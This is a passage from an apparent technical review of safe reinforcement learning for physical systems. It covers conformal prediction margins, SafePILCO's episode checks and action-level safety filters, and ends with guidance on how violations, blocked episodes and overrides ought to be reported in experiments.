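The margin has to cover the remaining error and the random disturbances, and it can grow quickly with the number of steps. If a small difference between two states can grow by a factor L at each step, the margin after k steps is the one-step error times 1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1). With L = 1.2, an error of 1 mm per step requires a margin of 47 cm after 25 steps.

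Prajapat and colleagues assume bounded disturbances and known limits on L and on how irregular the dynamics can be, but they do not assume that the real system is a draw from the model. Scampicchio and colleagues note that the irregularity limit is usually unknown, so in practice designers choose the resulting safety factor by rule of thumb. The method would still fail on the wet road if the designer had set these limits for dry roads only.

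### Measuring the model's errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin from the model's measured errors instead of relying on assumptions about the model. The designer sets aside some runs not used in training and records the largest prediction error in each. With 99 such runs, the margin is the 90th smallest of these errors. The prediction errors in a new run, drawn in the same way as the others, then all stay within the margin with a probability of at least 90%. This holds whether the errors come from the model or from the way its uncertainty is carried forward. The designer doesn't have to multiply probabilities across steps, because each run contributes only its largest error.

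Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use this method to certify neural-network policies in simulation. They calibrate the margins on 1,000 runs, then take another 2,000 starting states and check whether the predicted trajectories stay safe with these margins added. They also try setting a margin for each step and adding up the risks. The two versions give nearly the same result in most tests.

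With their settings, the certified probability that a run is safe is

(share of starting states that pass − 0.03) × 0.90 × 0.95

The 0.03 allows for testing only 2,000 starting states. Even if all of them pass, the result is 83%, so these settings could never certify a 10% risk limit. Stricter settings would widen the margins and let fewer starting states pass. The theorem also assumes that the margin is reliable for every starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. The margin could therefore fail more often for a car that approaches unusually fast.

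The main obstacle to checking a policy before an episode is that the calibration runs must use that same policy, so the machine has to run it many times before anyone knows whether it is safe. Prajapat and colleagues similarly object that conformal bounds typically become available only after execution. SafePILCO usually changes its policy after each executed episode, so the errors recorded under earlier policies provide no guarantee for the next one. Ma and colleagues likewise collect new runs with the current policy throughout training, without checking it first.

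Other work from 2026 deals with parts of this problem:

- *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) adds a test of whether the system is still in the region that the calibration data cover.
- *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) adjusts the margin to what the robot's sensors perceive of its surroundings. This could help on the wet road, but the guarantee covers only one step ahead.
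- *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) covers several steps ahead and updates its margin as the system runs. Its guarantee holds in the long run, so it does not limit the risk of the first episode.

### The first episodes run unchecked

SafePILCO does not check its initial random episodes, which make up a large part of its total running time. The swimming robot ran ten random episodes, then at most ten checked ones. For the heating task, Polymenakos and colleagues collected 72 hours of data before training and then ran five 12-hour episodes, so more than half of the 132 hours passed without a check. In the 2020 version of the junction task, they ran five random episodes and at most eight training episodes.

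Random driving at the junction is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the first episode would probably end in a crash. Both cars start 50 to 70 m from the centre at about 10 m/s. If the random forces on the controlled car roughly cancel out, it keeps its speed and reaches the zone less than two seconds before or after the other car. Each car takes two seconds to cross the zone, so from almost any starting position both will be inside it at the same time.

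The newer methods still have this gap. Ma and colleagues train their first model on random actions, and Goodall also starts with random experience. Goodall's method assumes a backup controller already known to be safe, but it still had some violations early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate. A designer who has such a controller can use it to collect the first data, but the model then learns mainly about the states the controller visits.

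## What changes when single actions are blocked instead of whole episodes?

During an episode, a safety filter tests each action that the learned policy proposes. Each test starts from the state the sensors have just measured, so the filter does not have to predict the whole episode in advance, as SafePILCO does. If the action looks unsafe, the filter executes a different one and the episode continues.

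Suppose the controlled car is 40 m from the centre of the junction, travelling at 10 m/s, and must stay out of the zone until the other car has passed. It can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². If it holds its speed for the next half second, it will be 35 m from the centre and can still stop at the edge of the zone. If it accelerates fully, it will be 34.75 m away at 11 m/s and will need 30.25 m to stop, which takes it well into the zone. At this moment, only accelerations from −2 to 0 m/s² are safe.

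### Replacing, projecting and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by how they deal with unsafe actions. *Replacement* swaps the policy's proposed action for any action known to be safe, such as a random safe action or the output of a simple backup controller. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Masking* removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

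If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the policy's output so its full range fits the safe range. The table shows what the car would do at the 40 m point, with accelerations in m/s².

| Proposed | Replacement by full braking | Projection | Masking by rescaling |
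|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

Rescaling changes safe proposals too, as the last row shows. (Krasowski and colleagues' version also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. At 40 m, that would leave only one action, holding speed.)

Replacement needs only one safe alternative and a way to check whether the proposed action is safe, while masking needs the whole set of safe actions at every step, which can take too long to compute. All three methods kept a simulated drone within its limits in one test. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average over five learning algorithms.

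A mask can also be gradual, making dangerous actions rarer while still allowing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that multiplies the probability of each action by the estimated probability that it is safe, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, a policy might accelerate with probability 0.6 and brake with probability 0.4. If accelerating has a 20% chance of being safe and braking is certainly safe, the probability of accelerating falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), or about 0.23.

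### Ways to test an action

A filter has to establish that the system can still stay safe after the action, not just that the next state is in the safe set.

*Reachability analysis* does this by calculating which states the system can reach. The most thorough version, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs analysis, computes the viability kernel in advance, assuming the worst disturbance at every moment. The filter then needs to intervene only at the kernel's edge. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 100 million points for the junction's four variables and 10¹⁶ for the swimming robot's eight. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four variables, and Oh and colleagues at six.

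Set-based reachability analysis, a version that needs less computation, encloses all the states that could follow an action in a simple shape and checks whether that shape lies in a region known to be safe. The shape usually includes some states the action couldn't lead to, so the filter may reject safe actions. The filter never allows an unsafe action, as long as the model covers everything the real system can do.

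A *control barrier function* h is positive inside a region that the controller can hold and zero at its edge. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

so h may fall quickly far from the edge but must stop falling when it reaches zero. For the car, h can be the spare distance, meaning the distance to the zone minus the distance needed to stop. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter allows full acceleration when the car has 40 m to spare. It forbids any acceleration at 20 m, demands braking at 1 m/s² at 10 m, and demands full braking at zero. At the 40 m point the car has 5 m to spare, so it must brake at 1.5 m/s², although it could safely hold its speed for another half second. A larger α would let it approach faster and brake later. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable h is hard to find, especially with moving obstacles.

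For many machines, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action, which makes projection cheap. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use a similar condition to keep a robot arm on its intended path. They learn a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of how far the arm is from the desired motion, and require it to shrink at a minimum rate. This reduces to a single condition b·τ ≤ c on the joint torques τ, and the nearest safe torque has an explicit formula:

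τ_safe = τ − b·max(0, b·τ − c)/|b|²

If b = (3, 4), c = 5 and the policy proposes torques of (2, 1), then b·τ is 10, which exceeds c by 5. The formula subtracts 0.2 × (3, 4), giving torques of (1.4, 0.2) and reducing b·τ to 5.

The formula fails where b is zero, because no torque then affects how fast the function shrinks. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that such states generally form a surface rather than an isolated point. Their filter always has a solution only if the arm's own motion makes the function shrink fast enough on that surface. As well as filtering actions, they penalise breaches of the condition during training through a Lagrange multiplier.

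The remaining approach is to simulate what happens if the system takes the proposed action and then tries to reach a safe resting state. *Predictive filters* search for a suitable sequence of actions at every step. If the search fails, the system follows the rest of the last plan that worked.

### Recovery with a learned model

Goodall uses a fixed backup controller for the recovery and a Gaussian process to predict it. The method chains the predictions by moment matching, as SafePILCO does. It also needs a region where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely despite disturbances. At the junction, the controller could brake the car to a stop, and the region could be all states where the car is stationary outside the zone.

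A state is *recoverable* if the system can take the learned policy's action for one step, hand over to the backup and reach the backup's region within N steps, without ever leaving the safe set. Since the prediction is uncertain, each step t has a tolerance ε(t), and the rule is

execute the learned policy's action if the state is recoverable with probability at least 1 − ε(t); otherwise, execute the backup's action

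The safety argument proceeds step by step. The episode starts in the region where the backup can keep the system. The learned policy's action passes the test only if the backup can recover from whatever state follows. If the next proposed action fails, the backup takes over and completes that recovery.

N has to be large enough for the car to complete its recovery. Braking from 10 m/s takes 5 seconds, or ten control steps. With N = 5, the car could not stop within five steps, so the filter would override every proposed action at that speed.

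Goodall's test uses only one action from the learned policy in its prediction. The remaining actions come from a linear backup controller, for which moment matching is easy to calculate. The learned policy can therefore be any neural network. SafePILCO has to carry a distribution of states through its policy at every step, which restricts it to a few kinds of policy.

### Adding up the tolerances

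As with the escape probabilities of the tube, adding the tolerances for all the steps gives an upper limit on the episode risk:

ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(T)

With a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ at each of 1,000 steps, this gives 1%. (The caption of Goodall's main results table gives this tolerance, but the bounds in the table match 10⁻⁴. For a 200-step balancing task, for example, it lists a 2% risk.)

Tolerances that shrink over time can limit the total risk over an endless run, but the test keeps getting stricter. If the tolerances follow a series that Goodall suggests and the total risk is 1%, the tolerance at the thousandth step is about one in a billion.

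To apply the junction's 10% limit over 50 steps, the filter could allow a risk of 0.2% at each step. The predicted position must then be 2.9 standard deviations clear of the zone. If that standard deviation is 2 m, the car has to wait 15.8 m from the centre. SafePILCO's check passed a car waiting at 14 m with the same uncertainty, because nearly all the permitted risk could fall in the four steps when the other car was crossing.

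Goodall's calculation may understate the risk of a recovery because its margin limits the probability of crossing each limit at each predicted step to at most ε(t). The total risk can be higher if the recovery passes close to several limits or stays close to one for many steps. If 20 predicted steps each had a risk of 10⁻⁴, the total could be as high as 0.2%.

A filter could instead estimate the risk by simulating many random recoveries. To show with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 10⁻⁴, it would need about 46,000 safe recoveries in a row before each action. Goodall's formula avoids this sampling. In a runtime test on the balancing task, choosing an action with the formula and a 20-step recovery took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds using 5,000 samples. Even 1.7 seconds is longer than the half second the filter would have at the junction.

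### What the recovery filter needs

Goodall assumes that the backup controller and its region are available before learning starts. The region has to withstand every disturbance within known bounds. Finding such a region normally requires a model of the dynamics, at least near the resting state, so the dynamics are not entirely unknown when learning begins. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall derived the backup from the simulator.

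The region also has to be large enough for the learned policy to act. The hopping robot's backup could keep it upright only near one posture. The robot stayed safe, but the filter overrode every action the learned policy chose. Goodall considers finding larger regions for such machines an open problem.

Finally, the Gaussian process has to be well calibrated, meaning that the true next state lies within the predicted uncertainty with high probability. Moment matching can cause errors in this filter too, but they have fewer steps to accumulate than in a whole-episode check. Each test starts from a new measurement and covers only the recovery, which at the junction takes about 11 steps instead of 50.

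### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

A filter takes choices away from the learner, so it might seem to reduce the best performance that the learner can reach. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not. Their filter has two properties in every state of the viability kernel:

- Whatever the policy proposes, the executed action is safe, meaning that every possible next state is also in the kernel.
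- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

They treat the filter as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action a, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the learner receives the reward and next state that follow from φ(s, a). If every episode starts in the kernel, training never causes a violation, algorithms that converge on ordinary problems also converge on this one, and the best policy with the filter performs as well as the best safe policy.

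The first result holds because the filter never executes an action that could take the system out of the kernel. The second follows from existing convergence proofs, which apply because the filter and the system together form an ordinary decision problem with fixed rules and bounded rewards.

The third result comes from comparing two equations for V(s), the highest expected return from state s:

with the filter: V(s) = max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E V(next state) ]

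best safe policy: V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ·E V(next state) ]

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so both maxima cover the same set of executed actions. The equations are therefore identical, and with a discount factor below 1 they have only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal in every state.

Suppose that at the 40 m point, holding speed is worth 8 and braking is worth 6. A proposal to accelerate is worth 8 if the filter changes it to holding speed and 6 if the filter changes it to braking. The best value is 8 either way, because the learner can propose holding speed directly. So in theory, the choice between replacement and projection does not affect the best achievable return.

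### When no perfect filter exists

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter exists. Building one requires knowing the exact viability kernel and, for every state in it, the exact set of safe actions. A learner that is still discovering how the machine behaves knows neither. With Gaussian disturbances, as in Polymenakos and colleagues' model, the kernel is empty, so the theorem applies to no states.

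A filter that blocks too little allows violations, while one that blocks too much can keep the system safe but may rule out the best policy. The junction filter with the braking backup blocks too much. Suppose the controlled car starts 50 m away and the other car starts 70 m away, both at 10 m/s. If the controlled car accelerates fully, it clears the zone after 4.2 seconds, and the other car does not arrive until 6 seconds. Crossing first is safe, but on the way the car passes a point where braking would leave it standing in the zone. The filter always stops the car before that point, so the learner can find the best policy that waits but never learns that crossing first is better.

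Oh and colleagues used approximate filters in their own simulations, because the observations had 40 or 72 dimensions. They trained one neural network to estimate how safe each state was and another to act as the backup. A filter that relied on the estimate alone allowed some violations, while one that simulated a recovery to a standstill allowed none.

The theorem describes only the end result of learning, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning for future work. The theorem also requires the same filter to stay in place after training. If a designer trains a policy without a filter and adds one later, the policy may keep outputting unsafe actions and the filter may keep correcting them. The resulting back-and-forth motion, known as *chattering*, can make the policy perform much worse.

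### What to record after an override

Suppose that the policy proposes full acceleration at the 40 m point and the filter holds the car's speed instead. The learning algorithm needs a record of the step, and the designer has to decide which action goes into it. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options:

- the proposed action with the reward received
- the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward
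- the executed action with the reward received
- two records, one of the executed action and one of the proposed action with the penalty

Recording the proposed action is correct if the filter counts as part of the environment, because proposing full acceleration does lead to constant speed in that environment. Recording the executed action describes the physical system correctly, but some algorithms assume that all their data come from the current policy, and this policy did not choose to hold speed.

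On the simulated drone, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides for both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action seemed to help with projection but reduced performance with replacement.

A dynamics model must be trained on the action the machine executed, rather than the one the policy proposed. Otherwise, when the filter blocks full acceleration, the model would learn that full acceleration leaves the car's speed unchanged. Goodall trains the Gaussian process on executed actions and then trains the policy inside that model, without the filter. If a simulated run becomes unsafe, it ends and earns no further reward. The policy can therefore learn from the consequences of its own proposed actions without putting the machine at risk.

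### When different proposals have the same result

With projection, accelerations of 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² all become 0 at the 40 m point, so they lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and shows how it can stall learning.

Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts the return from each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises the prediction. Suppose that gentle braking at 1 m/s² would earn the most, but the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s². The proposal is blocked and the car holds its speed. Slightly higher or lower proposals have the same result, so a perfectly accurate critic's predictions have no slope to follow. The policy keeps proposing acceleration, even though Oh and colleagues' theorem still guarantees that proposing gentle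 braking would be better. An inaccurate critic can help, because its errors may leave some slope.

The designer can instead treat the filter as part of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. But projection removes any change in the proposal straight towards the edge of the safe range, so the slope in that direction is always zero, however inaccurate the critic is. In their tests with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, this design did clearly worse on three of four tasks. For some algorithms with random policies, the two designs produce identical updates.

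The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalised reward = r − w·(proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 1, proposing 2 m/s² at the 40 m point incurs a penalty of 4, proposing 1 m/s² incurs a penalty of 1, and proposing 0 incurs none. The penalty now shrinks as proposals approach the safe range, so the learner can tell which direction to move in. The weight w is easier to choose than a penalty weight for violations, because the filter prevents violations whatever w is, and a poor choice only reduces performance.

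In principle, this penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. But a policy that adds random variation to its actions can't do this reliably when the best action lies at the edge of the safe range. Some of its proposals will fall outside, so the penalty pushes it further inside than is optimal. This may explain one of Markgraf and colleagues' results. With such a policy, the penalty improved performance on two balancing tasks but slightly reduced it on a navigation task where the shortest route ran close to obstacles. Large penalty weights also considerably reduced performance on one of the balancing tasks, a pendulum.

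Markgraf and colleagues also developed a separate critic, which predicts future penalties, as a remedy for the design with the filter inside the policy. With this or an older remedy, that design matched or beat the penalised alternative on all four tasks when using TD3. It took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### If the filter is later removed

A policy trained with a filter may be dangerous without it. If the filter always turned full acceleration into constant speed at the 40 m point, training did not discourage the learner from proposing full acceleration. Without the filter, the car would accelerate into the zone. Goodall's learned policies were still unsafe on their own at the end of training, even though each training run inside the model had ended at its first unsafe step.

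Penalising corrections makes the policy less dependent on the filter, but does not guarantee that the policy is safe without it. A designer who plans to remove the filter would have to test the policy on its own, for example with a check on the whole episode. SafePILCO does not have this problem in the same form, because each policy it runs has passed its check without a filter.

### A safe fallback at every moment

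When SafePILCO blocks an episode, it learns nothing new about the machine, which can lead to deadlock. A filter keeps the machine running and collecting data even when it rejects most of the proposed actions. But if the backup is in control most of the time, the data may be of limited use because they mainly show how the machine behaves under the backup.

A filter that blocks single actions needs a safe alternative in every state the system enters. Before an episode, the safe alternative is not to start, but once the episode is under way the system is already moving. A car can often stop, but a hopping robot in mid-air cannot. Other drivers can still hit a stopped car, and Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count. The filter also has to finish its calculation within one control step, whereas a check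 before the episode has no such limit.

Ascari and colleagues work at a level between single actions and whole episodes. Their learner chooses *options*, behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. They argue that checking only the next action can miss dangers such as accelerating towards a green light that may turn red.

Their method estimates the probability that the whole option is safe by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, much as SafePILCO does for an episode. Instead of calculating this from a model of the dynamics, the method learns it from experience through the relation

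safety of the option = safety of this step × (1 if the option ends here, otherwise the safety of the rest)

The gradual masking described earlier then makes the learner choose risky options less often. In a simulated city where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours, this reduced violations by 87% compared with the same learner without the shield, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method. The safety estimates in those runs started untrained. Training them in advance brought violations close to zero, but on a real machine the training data would have to be collected safely. The learner is also committed to an option until it ends, so a long option can still lead to danger that the estimate missed.

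## How are blocked episodes counted and reported?

An action overridden by a safety filter appears in the episode's recording, but a blocked episode produces no recording, so readers learn of it only if the researchers count it. Polymenakos and colleagues counted blocked episodes when they released SafePILCO in 2020. The table gives their results for three simulated tasks, as averages over ten runs with one standard deviation.

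| | Junction | Two-room heating | Swimming robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.49 |
| Best return | −10.7 ± 2.7 | 1.2 ± 0.9 | 11.6 ± 8.2 |
| Maximum episodes | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Blocked episodes | 1.4 ± 1.5 | 0 ± 0 | 1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Risk limit | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The first row gives violations per run during training. The paper does not specify whether it counts time steps or episodes, but for the swimmer it makes no difference. If the counts are whole numbers, an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.49 means that four of the ten runs had one violation each and the other six had none, for a total of four violating episodes.

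The best return is the highest return from any episode in which the system stayed within its limits. In their 2017 paper, Polymenakos and colleagues instead took the highest return from all ten checked episodes, whether or not the swimmer violated its limits. The two papers' figures for the swimmer are therefore not comparable, and the later test also allowed more episodes and twice the risk. The final controller may do worse than the best return, which tends to rise with the number of attempts. If returns varied at random around a fixed average, the best of 12 would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above that average.

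"Maximum episodes" is the largest number of episodes that any one run allowed. The blocked episodes at the junction were unevenly spread across the runs. They averaged 1.4 per run over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is possible only if at least three runs had no blocks and at least one had four or more.

### Which episodes to divide by

Calculating a violation rate requires knowing how many episodes ran. If blocked episodes count towards the maximum, the swimmer executed at most 10.9 episodes per run and violated its limits in 3.7% of them. If the maximum covers only executed episodes, the rate is 0.4/12, or 3.3%. The two figures are close because blocks were rare. If a check blocked 10 of 12 proposals and one of the other two episodes contained a violation, the rate would be 8% of all proposals but 50% of executed episodes.

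In the 2017 paper, blocked episodes do not appear to count towards the maximum number of episodes per run. The paper plots a run with 20 blocked proposals from an experiment that allowed 15 executed episodes per run. The 2020 software may follow the same rule, which a reader could check in the example scripts for the junction and the swimmer in its public GitHub repository, *A modern & clean implementation of the PILCO Algorithm in TensorFlow v2*.

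Both rates for the swimmer are also correct only if every run used its full allowance of episodes. SafePILCO stops when it has learned the task, so the number of executed episodes may be lower and the true rate higher. The main junction experiment of 2017 allowed 720 episodes, up to 15 in each of 48 runs, but only 526 were executed. Polymenakos and colleagues attribute the difference to blocking, but the 194 missing episodes are not a count of blocks. Fifteen of them belong to the one run that never executed a policy, and other runs may have stopped early because they had succeeded. A run could also have many blocks and still execute all 15 episodes. The 30 collisions in this experiment were 5.7% of executed episodes but 4.2% of allowed ones.

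The 2017 violation counts for the swimmer leave out the initial random episodes. The 2020 paper counts violations "during training", which probably leaves them out too. If so, a run in which the car crashed in all five random episodes at the junction could still appear in the table with no violations.

In the 2020 experiments, Polymenakos and colleagues tested the controller five times at each round of learning and averaged the results to measure performance more accurately. These extra episodes take only computing time in a simulator, but each would carry its own risk on a physical machine. The paper does not make clear whether its violation counts include them.

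### The number of blocks depends on the settings

After a block, SafePILCO's next search may return almost the same policy. In the earlier example of a fast policy and a cautious one, the search selects the cautious policy once the weight on safety exceeds 14.3. The number of blocks before that point depends on where the weight starts and how quickly it grows.

| Starting weight | Factor after each block | Blocked episodes |
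|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | any | 0 |

In all four cases, the machine runs the same cautious policy and is exposed to the same risk. A learner with six blocks is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than one with none. It may only have had a lower starting weight or smaller increases.

Researchers could also count the six refusals as one blocked episode, because the check refused the same policy each time. The 2020 paper counts episodes in which the check "prohibited interaction with the system", a definition that allows either count. Deciding which policies are distinct would be difficult because each new search changes the parameters slightly. It would be simpler to report both the total number of refusals and the number of times that at least one refusal delayed the next executed episode. In the example, these numbers would be six and one.

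### A blocked episode is not a proven rescue

The check blocked 14 episodes across the ten junction runs. Running each of them once would have caused an average of about 0.7 collisions if every blocked policy had a true risk just above the 5% limit, or 14 if every one was certain to collide. Nobody can tell from the count alone how many collisions the check prevented, because none of these episodes ran.

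Publishing the predicted risk of each blocked policy would help, because the sum of these risks is an estimate of how many violations the check prevented. But this estimate comes from the same model used to decide which policies to block, so any error in the model affects both the estimate and the blocking decisions.

In simulation, researchers can test decisions to block by running each blocked policy on a copy of the simulator. They can keep the resulting data away from the learner so that the experiment does not change. One episode per policy is not enough, because a policy with a 40% risk finishes most episodes safely even though blocking it was correct. With 400 episodes per policy, the standard error of a 5% risk estimate is about 1.1 percentage points. Testing all 14 blocked policies would take 5,600 simulated episodes.

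A *false alarm* is a block of a policy whose true risk was within the limit. Suppose that such a test covers 100 proposals and gives these results:

| True risk | Blocked | Allowed to run |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 18 | 2 |
| Within the limit | 12 | 68 |

Of the 30 blocks, 12 (40%) were false alarms. Those 12 made up 15% of the 80 acceptable policies. The check also let through 2 of the 20 policies that were too risky. A designer needs to know both error rates, because a check that blocked everything would never let a risky policy through. The Gaussian approximation and the assumption of independent steps can both cause false alarms, but Polymenakos and colleagues do not report how often false alarms occurred, even though all their tasks were simulated.

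On a physical machine, deliberately running blocked policies would defeat the purpose of the check. Researchers can still compare predicted risks with outcomes for the policies that ran. If the swimmer used all 120 allowed episodes and each had a risk of exactly 20%, about 24 would have contained a violation, but only four did. The policies that passed were much safer on average than the limit required. This could be because the model overstated the risk, or because their predicted risks were well below 20%. The predicted risks of the executed episodes would distinguish the two explanations.

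### What zero violations can show

SafePILCO recorded no violations in the heating task, with a maximum of 40 episodes over ten runs. The earlier calculation for test episodes, turned round, gives a 95% upper bound on the risk per episode after n independent episodes without a violation:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 40 episodes produce no violations, the upper bound on the risk per episode is 7.2%, so the risk could still be above the 5% limit. If every episode had a risk of exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no violations in 40 episodes would be 13%. It takes 59 episodes without a violation to bring the bound below 5%. For a large number n of such episodes, the bound is approximately 3/n.

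The paper's settings list three training episodes for the heating task, but its results table gives a maximum of four. With 30 episodes instead of 40, the bound is 9.5%.

At the junction, the bound is 3.7% if all 80 allowed episodes ran and 4.4% if the 14 blocked episodes were among those 80, leaving 66 that ran. Both are below the 5% limit, but if enough runs stopped early that fewer than 59 episodes were executed, the data would no longer support the limit at this confidence level.

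The evidence about the risk is about equally strong for the swimmer, which had four violations, and the heating task, which had none. Four violating episodes out of 120 give a 95% upper bound of about 7.5% on the swimmer's violation rate, far below its 20% limit. Many episodes with some violations can be better evidence that a limit is met than a few episodes with none.

These calculations assume independent episodes, but SafePILCO's are not. Within a run, each policy comes from a model trained on the earlier episodes, so a mistake in the model can affect several episodes in a row. The ten runs are closer to being independent. With no violations in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new run contains at least one is 26%. The policy also changes between episodes, so the 7.2% applies to the average risk of the policies that ran, and a single policy may have been riskier.

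### Steps, episodes and bursts

The same data can give very different violation rates depending on whether the rate is calculated by time step or by episode. In the 2017 heating experiment, Polymenakos and colleagues also ran PILCO without any protection. On average, a room was too warm in 26.1 of the 240 time steps (11%) and in 4.5 of the five episodes (90%). As at the junction, which rate matters more depends on how the damage happens.

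Researchers can also weight violations by severity and add them up over all of training. If a scrape counts as 1 and a crash as 100, however, a total of 100 could mean one crash or 100 scrapes. These totals never go down, so a fair comparison requires equal amounts of training. Oh and colleagues compared cumulative violations after 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on another. CPO took much longer to converge, so they marked its later total separately.

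Totals and averages do not show when violations happened. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies systems whose conditions change suddenly, therefore reports the highest violation rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps. A system that violates its limits in 500 of 100,000 steps has an overall violation rate of 0.5%, but its peak rate is 50% if all 500 violations fall within 1,000 consecutive steps. The paper also measures violations separately in the first 1,000 steps after each change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. A high figure for the first period and a low one for the second would indicate that the controller is unsafe while adapting but recovers.

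### Safe because nothing happened

A controller can avoid violations by doing very little. A car that stops 40 m from the junction and never moves again will not collide with anything. SafePILCO also had no collisions in the run where it never executed a policy. If unsolved runs were not counted, this failure would look like perfect safety.

*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, deals with this by counting opportunities for violations. For example, a rule about how to put down a cup applies only once the robot has picked one up. The benchmark divides violations by the number of times a rule came into force, and also reports *coverage*, which shows how much of the task the robot attempted. A robot that stalls early triggers few rules and has low coverage. At the junction, an opportunity could be an episode in which the controlled car comes within 20 m of the centre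 while the other car is crossing. If only two of 40 episodes contain such a meeting, the absence of collisions across all 40 is little evidence of safety.

Reporting task success beside safety serves a similar purpose. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) tests robots in a game where an attacker tries to get past a defender, and reports both the share of episodes without a violation and the share of games won. It also tests the competing methods with the same safety filter as its own. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether its method did better because of how it trained the policy or simply because it had a filter.

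### Counting interventions

When a filter or a person can step in, the violation count reflects the whole system, not just the learned policy. The *override rate* is the share of steps in which the filter replaced the policy's action. At a rate of 80%, for example, most of the actions came from the filter.

A filter may also fail to find an action that meets its safety condition. For example, the condition may require the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² when its brakes can manage only 2. Many filters then relax the condition by the smallest amount that makes a solution possible, and this amount is called *slack*. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports slack separately from violations because its safety guarantee does not hold at a step with slack. Such a step may still involve no violation, for instance if the car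 avoids a collision because the condition included a safety margin. On two simulated running robots, the paper's filter often needed slack, which limited how well it worked.

The smallest distance to the limit is also worth reporting. Two controllers may both finish with zero violations, even though one stays 5 m from the limit and the other sometimes comes within 5 cm of it. The second is much more likely to fail if conditions change slightly.

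Human interventions need to be counted separately, because if an operator catches a robot just before it falls, the log contains no violation. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey mainly about software agents, defines one intervention rate per task and another per step. The same definitions work for machines. If an operator steps in 20 times during ten episodes of 50 steps each, the rate per step is 4%. The share of episodes that needed help is 10% if all 20 interventions happened in one episode, but 100% if two happened in each.

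### Perfect safety with no learned behaviour

The hopping robot results in Goodall's experiments show why the override rate has to appear next to the safety result. With the recovery filter, the robot had a measured safety probability of 1.000 and a return of exactly 1,000. Two other filtering methods gave the same results. CPO, without a filter, had a return of 1,005 but a safety probability of 0.976.

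The filter overrode the policy's action at every step, so the backup controller produced these figures, which on their own make the filtered policy look excellent. The robot earned 1 unit of reward for each of the 1,000 steps it stayed upright and would have earned a bonus for moving forward, so a return of 1,000 means that it made no progress. Any other policy whose actions the filter always rejected would have scored the same.

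The perfect safety result is therefore evidence about the backup controller, not the learned policy. For other tasks, Goodall also tested the learned policy without the filter, which is safe to do in simulation. The published safety probabilities cover only the end of training, so they exclude violations early in training.

### The numbers a report needs

A reader can check most of the calculations above if a report gives these numbers for each run:

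- the risk limit, the length of an episode and the maximum number of episodes, with a note on whether blocks count towards it
- the number of initial episodes that ran without a check, and the violations in them
- the number of proposed, blocked and executed episodes, with the rule for counting repeated refusals
- the number of executed episodes with a violation, and the number of violating steps
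- the number of steps with an override and the number with a human intervention, and how many episodes contained each
- the return of the final policy, and whether it completed the task

Every proposed episode is either blocked or executed, so the blocked and executed counts should add up to the number proposed. The report should give these counts for each run, because averages can hide a run that never executed a policy. For simulations, it should also give the false-alarm rate and how often the final policy violates the safety limits with the filter turned off.

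## How do blocking and penalties compare in the same tests?

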